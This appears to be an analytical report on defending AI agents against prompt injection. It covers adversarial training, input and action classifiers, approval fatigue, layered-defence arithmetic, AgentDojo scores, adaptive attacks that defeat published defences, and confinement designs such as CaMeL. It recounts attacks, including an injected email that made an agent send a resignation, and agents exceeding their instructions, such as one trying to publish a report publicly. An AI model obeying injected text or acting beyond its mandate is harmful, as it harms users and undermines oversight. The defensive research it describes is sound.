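- Encoding converts the text into a different alphabet of symbols, which the model decodes as it reads. Weaker models made mistakes in decoding, so this suits only capable ones.

In each case the system prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to obey any instructions in marked text. The early results were excellent, but the test attacks were only meant to make the model output a particular word. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) later found that a version of marking was only marginally successful against stronger attacks on Google's model.

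They had more success with a plain warning against disclosing private information, placed after the untrusted text instead of before it. A drawback is that users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, for example with their accountant.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on them. Shi and colleagues prepared Gemini 2.5 in three steps:

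1. They generated varied conversations in which the model used tools such as email, and included invented private data that an attacker might want.
2. Automated attackers searched for injected text that made the model send out the data, and the team inserted thousands of successful examples into the conversations.
3. For each one, they obtained a safe answer by adding the warning to the model's input. They kept only answers in which the model ignored the attack and did what the user had asked.

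They then trained the model on the attacks paired with the safe answers. To check that it had not just memorized the examples, they tested it with tools they had left out of training. It resisted attacks better than its predecessor, though some still worked, and they saw no noticeable loss of ability on other tasks.

Shi and colleagues found that more capable models were sometimes easier to attack, because a model that follows instructions well may also follow an attacker's instructions well. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be safer. They also point out that nobody can list every possible attack, and they don't consider training a model to resist attacks sufficient by itself.

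OpenAI's automated attacker proposes a hostile text, and a simulator returns everything the Atlas browser agent would think and do in response. The attacker uses this to improve the text. In one case, it wrote an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had wanted an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It repeats this process as it discovers new attacks.

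OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's private reasoning. OpenAI hopes to use this access and its computing power to find attacks before criminals do. But OpenAI has to find and repair a great many weaknesses, because any one it misses is enough for a criminal.

### Classifiers on inputs and actions

A classifier is a program, often another language model, that sorts material into categories such as safe and dangerous. Companies can use one to screen what an agent reads. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that its browser agent receives, including hidden text and manipulated images. Screening takes time, so *Engineering trust*, a Help Net Security article by the security lead for a Fitbit health assistant, recommends using a small, fast model.

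OpenAI doubts that a screening classifier can catch the best prompt injections. Recognising a well-written one is like recognising a lie, and the classifier often lacks the context to do it. For example, an email claiming that a lamp is cracked reads the same whether or not the claim is true.

Classifiers can check what an agent reads or what it is about to do, and Claude Code's auto mode does both. One classifier scans files and web pages and adds a warning if something looks like an injection. Another checks commands and other risky actions before they run. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so text planted in a file can't reach it directly. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to a website, this classifier receives the agent's attempt to send them, but no user message requesting it.

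Anthropic also removes the agent's own explanations from the classifier's input, because a misled agent could argue persuasively for a bad action. But this removes useful evidence. If the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented.

This check applies regardless of what caused the action, so it also covers the honest mistakes that security standards tend to neglect. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, even though no attacker was involved.

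The classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

### Human confirmation and approval fatigue

Agents can also request the user's confirmation before taking consequential actions, as OpenAI's browser agent does before it buys something or sends an email. If ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, OpenAI's software may show the user the exact information and ask for their consent. Anthropic's 2025 browser pilot required users to confirm purchases and publication, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*.

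Permission requests fail when people approve them out of habit, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the coding agent's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

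Anthropic used the study to justify replacing these requests with its classifier, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. But an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent still often approved some kind of action without a close look. Developers who knew about security incidents approved actions this way more often than the others, so that knowledge didn't seem to help.

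The wording of approval requests matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that users' review of agents' actions contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request may show a command that runs a script but not what the script will delete.

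Asking people fewer, larger questions may work better. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. Users presumably reject some plans over taste rather than safety, but they evidently read them. This is a reason for the retailer to ask staff about the few refunds above €50 and leave small ones to the limits in code.

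### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

If three layers of defence each stopped 90% of the attacks that reached them, then of 10,000 attacks, 1,000 would get past the first layer but only 10 would get past all three. Imperfect defences are therefore worth combining, since no single layer has to be very good.

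Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that the second layer catches 90 per cent of the attacks that the first one missed, even though those may be the hardest to recognise. If the attacks that get past the first layer also get past the other two for the same reason, for instance because they read like ordinary business emails, the three layers together still miss 10 per cent.

Anthropic's experiment allows a rough check of whether the two layers miss commands independently. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 11.0 per cent, and the testers approved 86.4 per cent. If these misses were independent, 9.5 per cent (0.110 × 0.864) would have passed both. But the testers refused only 6 of the 116, so 110 commands, or 10.4 per cent, would have passed both. The testers were worse at catching the commands that the classifier missed than the rest.

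A layer also has to be able to block an attack by itself. Anthropic's action classifier has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flags. On ordinary traffic, the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. But because it can clear actions that the first stage flagged, it raised the share of data-leak attempts that the classifier missed from 1.8 to 5.7 per cent in a synthetic test. Multiplying the two stages' miss rates would therefore give far too low a figure for the classifier as a whole.

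A developer also can't work out how often attacks will get past three layers of defence by multiplying miss rates from different papers. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that results for defences at different layers aren't directly comparable. The reliable method is to attack the whole system and count how many attacks get through.

False alarms add up too. If each of three independent layers wrongly stops 1 per cent of harmless emails, together they stop 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. At 1,000 harmless emails a day, staff would have to handle about 30 customer emails by hand.

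### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Even if three independent layers cut the success rate of an attack to 0.1 per cent, a fraudster who sends 1,000 emails has a better than even chance that at least one will work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it said that a 1 per cent success rate against its browser agent "still represents meaningful risk".

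The formula assumes that p stays the same and that the attempts are independent. If a fraudster sends an identical email 1,000 times, the attempts are not independent, because the model will tend to respond the same way each time, and the formula overstates the danger. If he learns from each failure, p rises over successive attempts, and the formula understates the danger.

The defender can also reduce n. Claude Code stops and asks a person after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The retailer could send a customer's emails to staff after two suspicious ones, though a fraudster can get around this by opening new accounts.

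### When the cheaper option is good enough

If the refund limits stay in place, letting the assistant act alone is clearly cheaper for the retailer than having staff check its drafts. At 3,000 complaints and unusual questions a day, checking would take 50 hours and cost €1,250 at €25 an hour. If 30 of those emails were attacks and the layers of defence missed 10 per cent of them, three would succeed and the retailer would lose at most €150.

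Without the €50 limit, three refunds of €400 would cost €1,200, and most of the saving would disappear. If a fraudster found wording that always worked, the daily limit would still cap the loss at €2,000 a day. The retailer could survive that for a few days while it noticed the problem and switched the assistant off. A hospital or a bank may have no comparable limit on the harm from one successful attack, in which case a low average failure rate offers little reassurance.

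### Training as a design choice, and the overlap with confinement

A developer who trains a model to respect an order of authority is making a design choice, because training happens before deployment. But unlike removing a tool, training leaves the model able to request a €400 refund. The request becomes less likely, and how likely it is depends on what the attacker writes.

Classifiers are added mitigations, but confirmation can be built into the system's design. For example, the refund service can reject any payment above €50 that a staff member hasn't approved, whatever the model does. If the model is only instructed to ask first, a successful injection may override that instruction.

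The labs also use confinement. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* lists isolated environments and a logged-out browsing mode alongside training and monitoring. OpenAI also looks for combinations of a source, through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a sink, an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. This resembles the reasoning behind Willison's trifecta. Shi and colleagues want defences at every level, down to the hardware. Even auto mode applies fixed permission rules before its classifier runs.

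The remaining disagreement is about how much an agent should be able to do when the model fails. Because customers want agents that can handle unplanned work, the laboratories grant broader permissions than supporters of confinement would, and rely on the model's judgement for much of what fixed rules don't cover. But Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions on high-stakes infrastructure.

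## Security and usefulness compared in tests

Supporters of confinement and the AI companies disagree on two testable questions: whether a trained model can refuse an attacker's instructions reliably enough to protect the tools it controls, and how much confinement reduces the useful work an agent can do.

Test results depend heavily on which attacks the testers use, and an agent that resists every known injection may still follow a new one. A security score also means little without a measure of usefulness, because an agent that does nothing is perfectly secure.

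### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Much of the research uses a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AgentDojo*. They built four simulated environments: an office with email and a calendar, a workplace chat, a travel agency and an online bank. They wrote 97 tasks for a user to request, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and 27 goals for an attacker, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives

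(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 security cases.

In each case, the attacker's text is somewhere the agent will read during the task. Afterwards, ordinary code checks what has changed in the simulated bank or inbox. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't want a language model as the judge, because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

The benchmark produces three scores:

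- benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it
- utility under attack, the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects
- attack success rate, the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

A low attack success rate means little without the other two scores, because the agent may just be too weak to do what the attacker wants, such as make a bank transfer. This is probably why the more capable models in the 2024 tests tended to be easier to attack. The best model completed less than 66 per cent of the tasks when it was not under attack. Attacks on the best agents succeeded in less than 25 per cent of cases, and adding a detector cut this to 8 per cent.

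AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). It can also give an agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to show whether the agent could have carried it out. InjecAgent, an earlier and simpler benchmark, gave the model a single poisoned tool result and didn't test planning. According to Syed and colleagues, a GPT-4 agent failed on it about a quarter of the time.

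Siu and colleagues object that several benchmarks define prompt injection to include any instruction found in data. An assistant that ignored every instruction in an email would look very secure on such a benchmark, but it would be useless to a user who forwards a colleague's list of chores and asks the assistant to work through it.

### Why fixed attacks overstate security

Debenedetti and colleagues intended other researchers to keep adding attacks to AgentDojo, because it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. Many developers have instead tested their defences only on the attacks that came with a benchmark. This is like tuning a spam filter until it catches all of 100 saved emails, which does not show that it will catch new spam.

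In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they must defeat. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden material out of the model. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

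The team used several kinds of automated attacker, including a language model that learned from its successes and failures and a search program that kept varying its most promising texts. For each defence, they picked the attacker they expected to do best. They also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

| Defence | Approach | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
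|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised warning against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
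| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether input disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1 per cent of AgentDojo's own attacks, and MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a rate of 2 per cent.

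The human attackers did better still. On a selected set of scenarios that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent and the people, as a group, succeeded in all of them. The group was counted as successful if any one of its hundreds of members succeeded. That is a fair way to judge a defence that any stranger can attack, but it exaggerates what a typical fraudster could do alone.

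These attackers also had advantages that the retailer's fraudster would lack. They had large computing budgets, and their search program received each detector's rating of how suspicious its text was. The defences faced different tests, so their percentages can't be used to rank them. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence because they stop unsophisticated attacks, but combining several detectors didn't stop adaptive attacks.

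None of the 12 defences confined the agent as CaMeL does, so the experiment did not test how a confinement system would fare against an equally determined attacker. Five of the researchers had also helped design CaMeL, which gave them some reason to want other defences to fail. But the team also included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all rely heavily on trained resistance.

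Nasr and colleagues are pessimistic about training as a defense, but they make an exception for training against attacks that a program keeps strengthening during the process. In image recognition, this gave meaningful protection against attacks of that kind, while training on a fixed set of attacks failed. OpenAI and Google have since trained models against automated attackers, so the 2025 results may not hold for newer models.

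### Results for current models

The old benchmarks no longer separate the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and Anthropic reports that most public ones are saturated too. Both companies now test against stronger attackers.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the report it published with the model in July 2026, covers four tests. The security company Gray Swan built one of them with Anthropic, other developers and the British and American government AI institutes. It uses 1,130 fixed attacks in 28 scenarios. People found these attacks in a competition, and the organisers kept those that worked on many models. In the other three tests, attackers refine their text through trial and error against agents that write code, operate a computer through its screen, or browse the web.

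The table gives results for models that reason at length before acting. The last three columns show how many scenarios an attacker broke at least once, first without added safeguards and then, after the arrow, with them.

| Model | Fixed attacks, 15 attempts | Coding, 200 attempts | Computer use, 200 attempts | Browser, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 → 15 of 40 | 7 → 8 of 14 | 81 → 1 of 129 |
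| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 → 5 of 40 | 4 → 4 of 14 | 9 → 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 → 11 of 40 | 4 → 3 of 14 | 71 → 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 → 4 of 40 | 1 → 1 of 14 | 11 → 0 of 129 |

Models can be compared only within a column, because the scenarios, attackers and numbers of attempts differ between columns. The safeguards in the coding and computer use tests are probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test also uses the classifier that checks the agent's actions. Small differences are probably noise, since probes are unlikely to make Mythos 5 easier to attack.

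Averages in these tests hide differences between scenarios. In coding, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only 0.56 per cent of attempts, or about 45 of 8,000, but all the successes were in 13 of the 40 scenarios. A company that deploys the model can't easily tell whether its own system resembles those 13 or the other 27.

Anthropic also ran the fixed attacks against competitors' models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5 per cent of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller GPT-5.6 models did worse, at 30.4 and 43.9 per cent. The comparison isn't independent, since Anthropic was measuring its competitors. However, it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have had some, so that difference doesn't obviously favour Claude.

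Gray Swan published its own comparison in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks, and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was at the other end, at 94.3 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

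Nvidia publishes Nemotron's weights, and such open models were generally more vulnerable in the tracker's results. The retailer might prefer to run an open model on its own servers to keep customers' emails private, but it would then depend much more on the limits built into its software.

Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. It developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, so it isn't entirely independent of the industry. Nvidia's model came last, which is some reassurance that the partnership didn't favor Nvidia.

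Figures for other recent models are less detailed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 also improved. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites an OpenAI figure that implies about one failure in 35 when injected instructions arrive in outside content. That figure can't be compared with the others without the number of attempts and the type of attacker.

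Another test suggests that a good score may depend on who is attacking. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* sets agents long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company claims that attacks in it succeed more often than those in other benchmarks, on models from every provider. It also claims that no other known benchmark has attacks that worked on Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's 2.5 per cent. PromptArmor is a security company and benefits when customers worry about injection, so its claims need independent checking.

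### Whether better training changes the 2025 conclusion

Trained resistance to attacks has clearly improved quickly. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and 200 attempts broke 78.6 per cent of scenarios. That percentage matches 11 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic used 14 scenarios again in July. If the scenarios were the same, the number attackers broke fell from 11 to one in about five months, without any added safeguards.

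Results from a previous Gray Swan benchmark show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 33.6 per cent of the time with ten attempts and 63 per cent of the time with 100. Rival models did worse, with rates as high as 92 per cent. Gray Swan has since changed its test, so the fall to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 overstates the improvement by an unknown amount.

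The best models now offer real resistance to adaptive attackers. An attacker who had 200 attempts at each of 14 screen-based tasks succeeded on only one. Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that several trained defences gave essentially no protection against adaptive attackers is no longer a fair description of these models.

But Anthropic's tests were easier on the model than the 2025 experiment in some respects. The coding attacker used what it had learned from attacking earlier models, so it could have missed weaknesses specific to Opus 5. The fixed attacks did not adapt to the model. People were the most successful attackers in the 2025 experiment, but Anthropic was still setting up its public bounty for attacks on Opus 5 when it published the system card.

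Anthropic replies that its tests are harsher than real life in other ways. Its attackers could practise on the exact scenario, whereas a criminal usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent and risks detection with every attempt. This is a good point about custom systems like the retailer's, but a weaker one about a browser agent sold to the public, because a criminal can subscribe and practise using his own account.

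The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a test in which no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That result required the added safeguards, and attackers broke 11 scenarios without them. Even with the safeguards, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. That calculation assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what users will meet, but attackers choose the scenarios that suit them.

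Resistance also varies between types of agent. Mythos 5 was among the stronger models in coding, but attackers broke it in 71 browser scenarios, compared with nine for Sonnet 5. VentureBeat noted similar differences in the results for Opus 4.8. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models from six companies on AgentDojo to see whether a security ranking from one route of attack holds for another. A company choosing a model for a browser agent should therefore look for results from browser tests, preferably with its own tools connected.

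A trained model can now guard its own boundary well enough to deter casual attackers and frustrate many serious ones, but not yet well enough to be the only protection for something its owner must not lose. With this improvement, the retailer should expect to rely on its refund limit less often, but it still needs the limit.

### How much work confinement gives up

CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77 per cent of user tasks under its security guarantee on AgentDojo, a benchmark Debenedetti had also led, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. That is a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the undefended agent could do. An earlier version of the paper gave 67 per cent, so the rough size of the loss is more informative than the exact figure.

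CaMeL also needed nearly three times as many tokens. Suppose the retailer pays 2 cents to process an email without CaMeL. At 3,000 emails a day, using it would raise the daily bill from €60 to about €170. The extra €110 is much less than the €1,250 it would cost to have staff check every draft. The extra computation would matter more to a company that processes millions of emails, or to a user waiting for an answer.

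The completion rate doesn't measure how often an agent interrupts the user. One AgentDojo task is to invite Dora to a chat group using the email address on her website. Someone else controls that page, so a cautious policy would make the agent ask the user before sending the invitation. If the user approves, the task counts as completed despite the interruption. An agent that asks five questions while completing 77 tasks is much more useful than one that asks fifty, and less likely to cause approval fatigue. Prudentia, the planner built on FIDES, is meant to reduce these interruptions, so tests of it should count them as well as completed tasks.

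The Microsoft designers of FIDES also reported that, on AgentDojo, it could complete a broad range of tasks while enforcing its policies. A fair comparison with CaMeL requires the same underlying model, policies and treatment of user approvals. A stronger model or a more permissive policy raises the completion rate of either design.

Results on AgentDojo probably understate how much usefulness an agent would lose to confinement in some jobs. The benchmark's tasks need at most 18 tool calls, and an agent can plan many of them in advance. Designs that require the agent to plan first are much less suited to software repair. Hu and colleagues also complain that existing designs often need an engineer to build a separate workflow for each kind of task.

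Twin Agent's designers tested this looser form of separation on AgentDojo, on DecodingTrust-Agent, which is another set of tool-using tasks, and on real software bugs. For the software tests, they planted instructions in the bug reports telling the agent to write or delete a file. They report that Twin Agent prevented the attacks while keeping most of its usefulness, and that it outperformed stricter forms of separation.

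The designers could also adjust the balance between security and usefulness by changing the length limit on hints, since a longer hint helps with the work but gives an attacker more room for an injection. Twin Agent's security therefore depends partly on that limit. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, has observed attackers using long, code-like passages, which fits the designers' assumption that short injections fail, at least for now.

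Trained defences also reduce usefulness. Nasr and colleagues found that detectors raised more false alarms on harmless text than the other defences, and making them strict enough to catch subtle attacks would cause more false alarms. Siu and colleagues think any filter that ignores who wrote a request will face this trade-off.

### Guarantees and measured rates

A guarantee and a test result support different conclusions, even though both may amount to "no attack succeeded". If the browser test finds no successful attack on Opus 5, that shows only that the attackers who took part did not find wording that worked. If CaMeL blocks an email to an unapproved address, the attack's wording makes no difference, because the interpreter does not use it.

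| Defence | What follows from the design | What it depends on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund limit in code | The retailer pays out no more than €2,000 a day | Correct code and a single daily total | Whether each refund is deserved |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't change the plan, and a policy checks the data in each tool call | A correct interpreter, sound policies and an honest request | False data in permitted actions, and careless approvals |
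| FIDES | Data can't flow directly where its labels forbid | Correct labels and a planner without a planted trigger | What an observer infers from the agent's actions |
| Twin Agent | The agent with tools never reads untrusted text apart from short hints | Short injections failing against the model | A short injection that works |
| Trained model with classifiers | No limit on what a successful attack can do | Attackers not finding the right words | Any attack unlike those in training and tests |

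The guarantees in the table apply to a design, and software can fail to follow its design. Running AgentDojo on a confined agent is therefore still worthwhile, mainly to find programming mistakes and missing rules. The benchmark's standard attacks are poorly suited to this because they are designed to persuade a model. A tester who knows CaMeL would look for mislabelled data, or for a permitted action that does harm when given a false value. Nasr and colleagues' advice to attack the particular defence applies here as much as it does to defences based on training.

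Engineers also repair the two kinds of defence differently. If a tester gets past a policy engine, an engineer can usually find and add the missing condition, which then blocks the attack however it is worded. If the defence is a trained model, the company can train it on that attack and similar ones, but this only makes later attacks less likely to succeed, and the company has to test the model again to measure by how much.

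CaMeL's 77 per cent and Opus 5's 2.0 per cent can't be meaningfully compared, because the first is the share of useful tasks completed and the second is the share of attacks that succeeded. CaMeL was also tested with older models. A fair comparison would test one current model on the same tasks against the same adaptive attackers, first with confinement and then with probes and classifiers, and would count completed tasks, harmful actions, tokens and interruptions each time. It should also test both defences together, because a model that resists most injections would make fewer mistakes inside a confined system too.

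AgentDojo's security scores would need careful interpretation in a comparison of designs, because they count only attacks that achieve the attacker's listed goal. Suppose an injected email makes a confined assistant give its user a false summary of her day, but the assistant moves no money and sends no message. Unless misleading her was the listed goal, AgentDojo records a failed user task and not a successful attack. On such tests, a design that prevents theft but allows false summaries would get a perfect security score, and the false summaries would lower only its score for utility under attack.

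### Adoption in widely used products

Anthropic's products rely mainly on the learned layers. Every instance of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, uses probes to inspect incoming data. The stronger combination of probes and an action classifier is available in all Anthropic products that connect to Chrome. Neither defence separates planning from reading as CaMeL does, or tracks labels as FIDES does.

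This fits the 2026 claim that no mainstream product had adopted CaMeL. The claim is plausible but unconfirmed, because one company's safeguards are weak evidence about a whole industry, and a product could use parts of the design without using the name.

Simpler forms of confinement, such as OpenAI's isolated environments and Claude Code's fixed permission rules, are much better established. They are easier to sell because they work with an agent that decides its next step as it goes. A full CaMeL system requires someone to write policies for every tool, and a general-purpose assistant keeps gaining new tools.

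The retailer is in a better position than the companies that make such assistants, because an engineer could write the policies for its two tools in a few days. The designs hardest to fit into a mass-market product may be practical for a company building one agent for its own use.

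## Whether secure design and certification prevent incidents in practice

Tests like AgentDojo can't show whether companies with better designs or security certificates suffer less harm in practice. Answering that question takes years of records, which hardly exist yet for AI agents. The best long-run record is for ordinary software, Google's Android phone operating system.

### Memory-safe languages in Android

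Programs written in C or C++ manage the computer's memory directly. Suppose a programmer reserves space for a 16-character name and forgets to check the length. If someone enters 40 characters, the extra 24 overwrite whatever is stored next to the name, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the device. Using memory after the program has released it can be just as dangerous. Both are memory-safety errors. Rust, a memory-safe language, prevents most of them. Its compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code that might use released memory, and the finished program stops if it tries to write past the reserved space.

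Around 2019, the Android team began prioritising memory-safe languages for new code. Google (2024) reports that memory-safety errors made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 per cent in 2024, compared with an industry norm of 70 per cent. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that their share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025.

The share of one kind of error can fall just because other kinds become more common, so the counts matter too. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities for 2019 and fewer than 50 for 2024, and ThreatDown reports 85 for 2022. Google projected 36 for 2024, based on the 27 it had counted by September. The count therefore fell along with the share, though it rose slightly in 2023.

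If the shares and counts cover the same vulnerabilities, the total fell from about 293 in 2019 to about 150 in 2024, but the number of other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to about 114. Changing the programming language reduced one kind of error but had no obvious effect on others, such as missing permission checks.

These figures count vulnerabilities and don't show how many phones attackers broke into. Google says memory-safety errors tend to be more severe than others and more likely to attract attackers, so having fewer of them should mean less harm.

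### Why new code mattered most

Google left most of the old code alone, and in 2024 the majority of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. The number of vulnerabilities fell anyway because most of them are in new or recently changed code. People find and fix the older ones over time. If a vulnerability lasts λ years on average, the share that remains after t years is

e^(−t/λ).

Google used an average vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years in a simulation. With exponential decay, e^(−5/2.5), or about 14 per cent, of vulnerabilities would remain after five years, so new code would have about 7.4 times as many per line as five-year-old code. A study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which imply a factor of 3.4. Under either estimate, a company reduces vulnerabilities most by changing how it writes new code, provided that somebody keeps repairing the old code.

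In the simulation, the code base doubled every six years and the move to safe languages took ten years. The number of vulnerabilities fell even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing.

Android did even better than the simulation, possibly because Google was also making its older code safer. Nobody can say exactly how much of the decline came from Rust, because there was no version of Android without it for comparison. However, Vander Stoep reports only one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code.

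One case is too few for a precise estimate. If errors occur at random, finding one in 5 million lines is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true average of up to about 4.7. Even that rate would be roughly a thousand times lower than in C and C++. A bigger uncertainty is that researchers have had much less time to examine the Rust code. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reported that researchers had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in the first 1.5 million lines of Rust by December 2022, but Google didn't expect that to last.

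The one near miss also shows why Google keeps its other defences. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler can't check. An error in one of these sections nearly reached the public before Google caught it. Even if it had been released, attackers couldn't have exploited it on devices that use Android's memory allocator, the software that hands out memory to programs. The allocator also made the error easier to find, because the program crashed instead of silently corrupting its data.

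Rust also seems to have saved the Android team work. Rust changes spend about 25 per cent less time in code review than C++ changes, and engineers roll back medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Google didn't choose the language for each project at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work people do in Rust. But engineers are much more likely to adopt a safe design that saves them time than one like CaMeL, which costs more to run.

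### Where the comparison with learned models fails

A compiler can enforce memory safety because the property has an exact definition. There is no exact definition of the rule that a model should ignore a fraudster's instructions but follow an honest customer's, so no compiler can reject a model that breaks it.

AI models don't become more secure with age the way old code can. When an Android engineer fixes an error, the fix stays in place until someone edits that part of the program. Retraining a model can change all its weights, so developers can't leave an old part unchanged while they fix its remaining weaknesses. A new version may resist last year's attacks but fail against one that the old version resisted.

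The comparison works much better for the software around a model, where the safetensors format and policy engines rule out particular harms, much as Rust does. The retailer can also follow Google's approach by first building every new tool with strict permissions, then replacing old tools as time allows. This should prevent the kinds of harm its rules cover, but other kinds may become more common, as seems to have happened in Android.

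### What studies of ISO/IEC 27001 certification measure

The evidence for certified security management is much weaker. Comparing breaches at companies with and without ISO/IEC 27001 certification can mislead, because the two groups differ from the start. Mirtsch et al. (2021) found that larger and more innovative companies were more likely to be certified. These companies probably attract more attackers, which would hide any benefit of certification. The comparison could also overstate the benefit, because careful companies choose to get certified and might have had fewer breaches anyway.

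Most studies have measured outcomes other than breaches. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* reviews several that looked at share prices. One found that certification announcements had no significant effect at 32 American companies. Another compared 25 certified companies in Europe and the US with uncertified ones in the same sectors, and also found no benefit. A third examined 111 announcements and found that share prices rose.

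*Information security and value creation* (Podrecca, 2022) found that certification was associated with higher profitability and labour productivity, in a sample that Özmen and colleagues report as 143 US-listed companies. But profits may rise because the certificate wins contracts, and share prices reflect what investors believe about a company's security, so both could rise even if certification did not reduce breaches.

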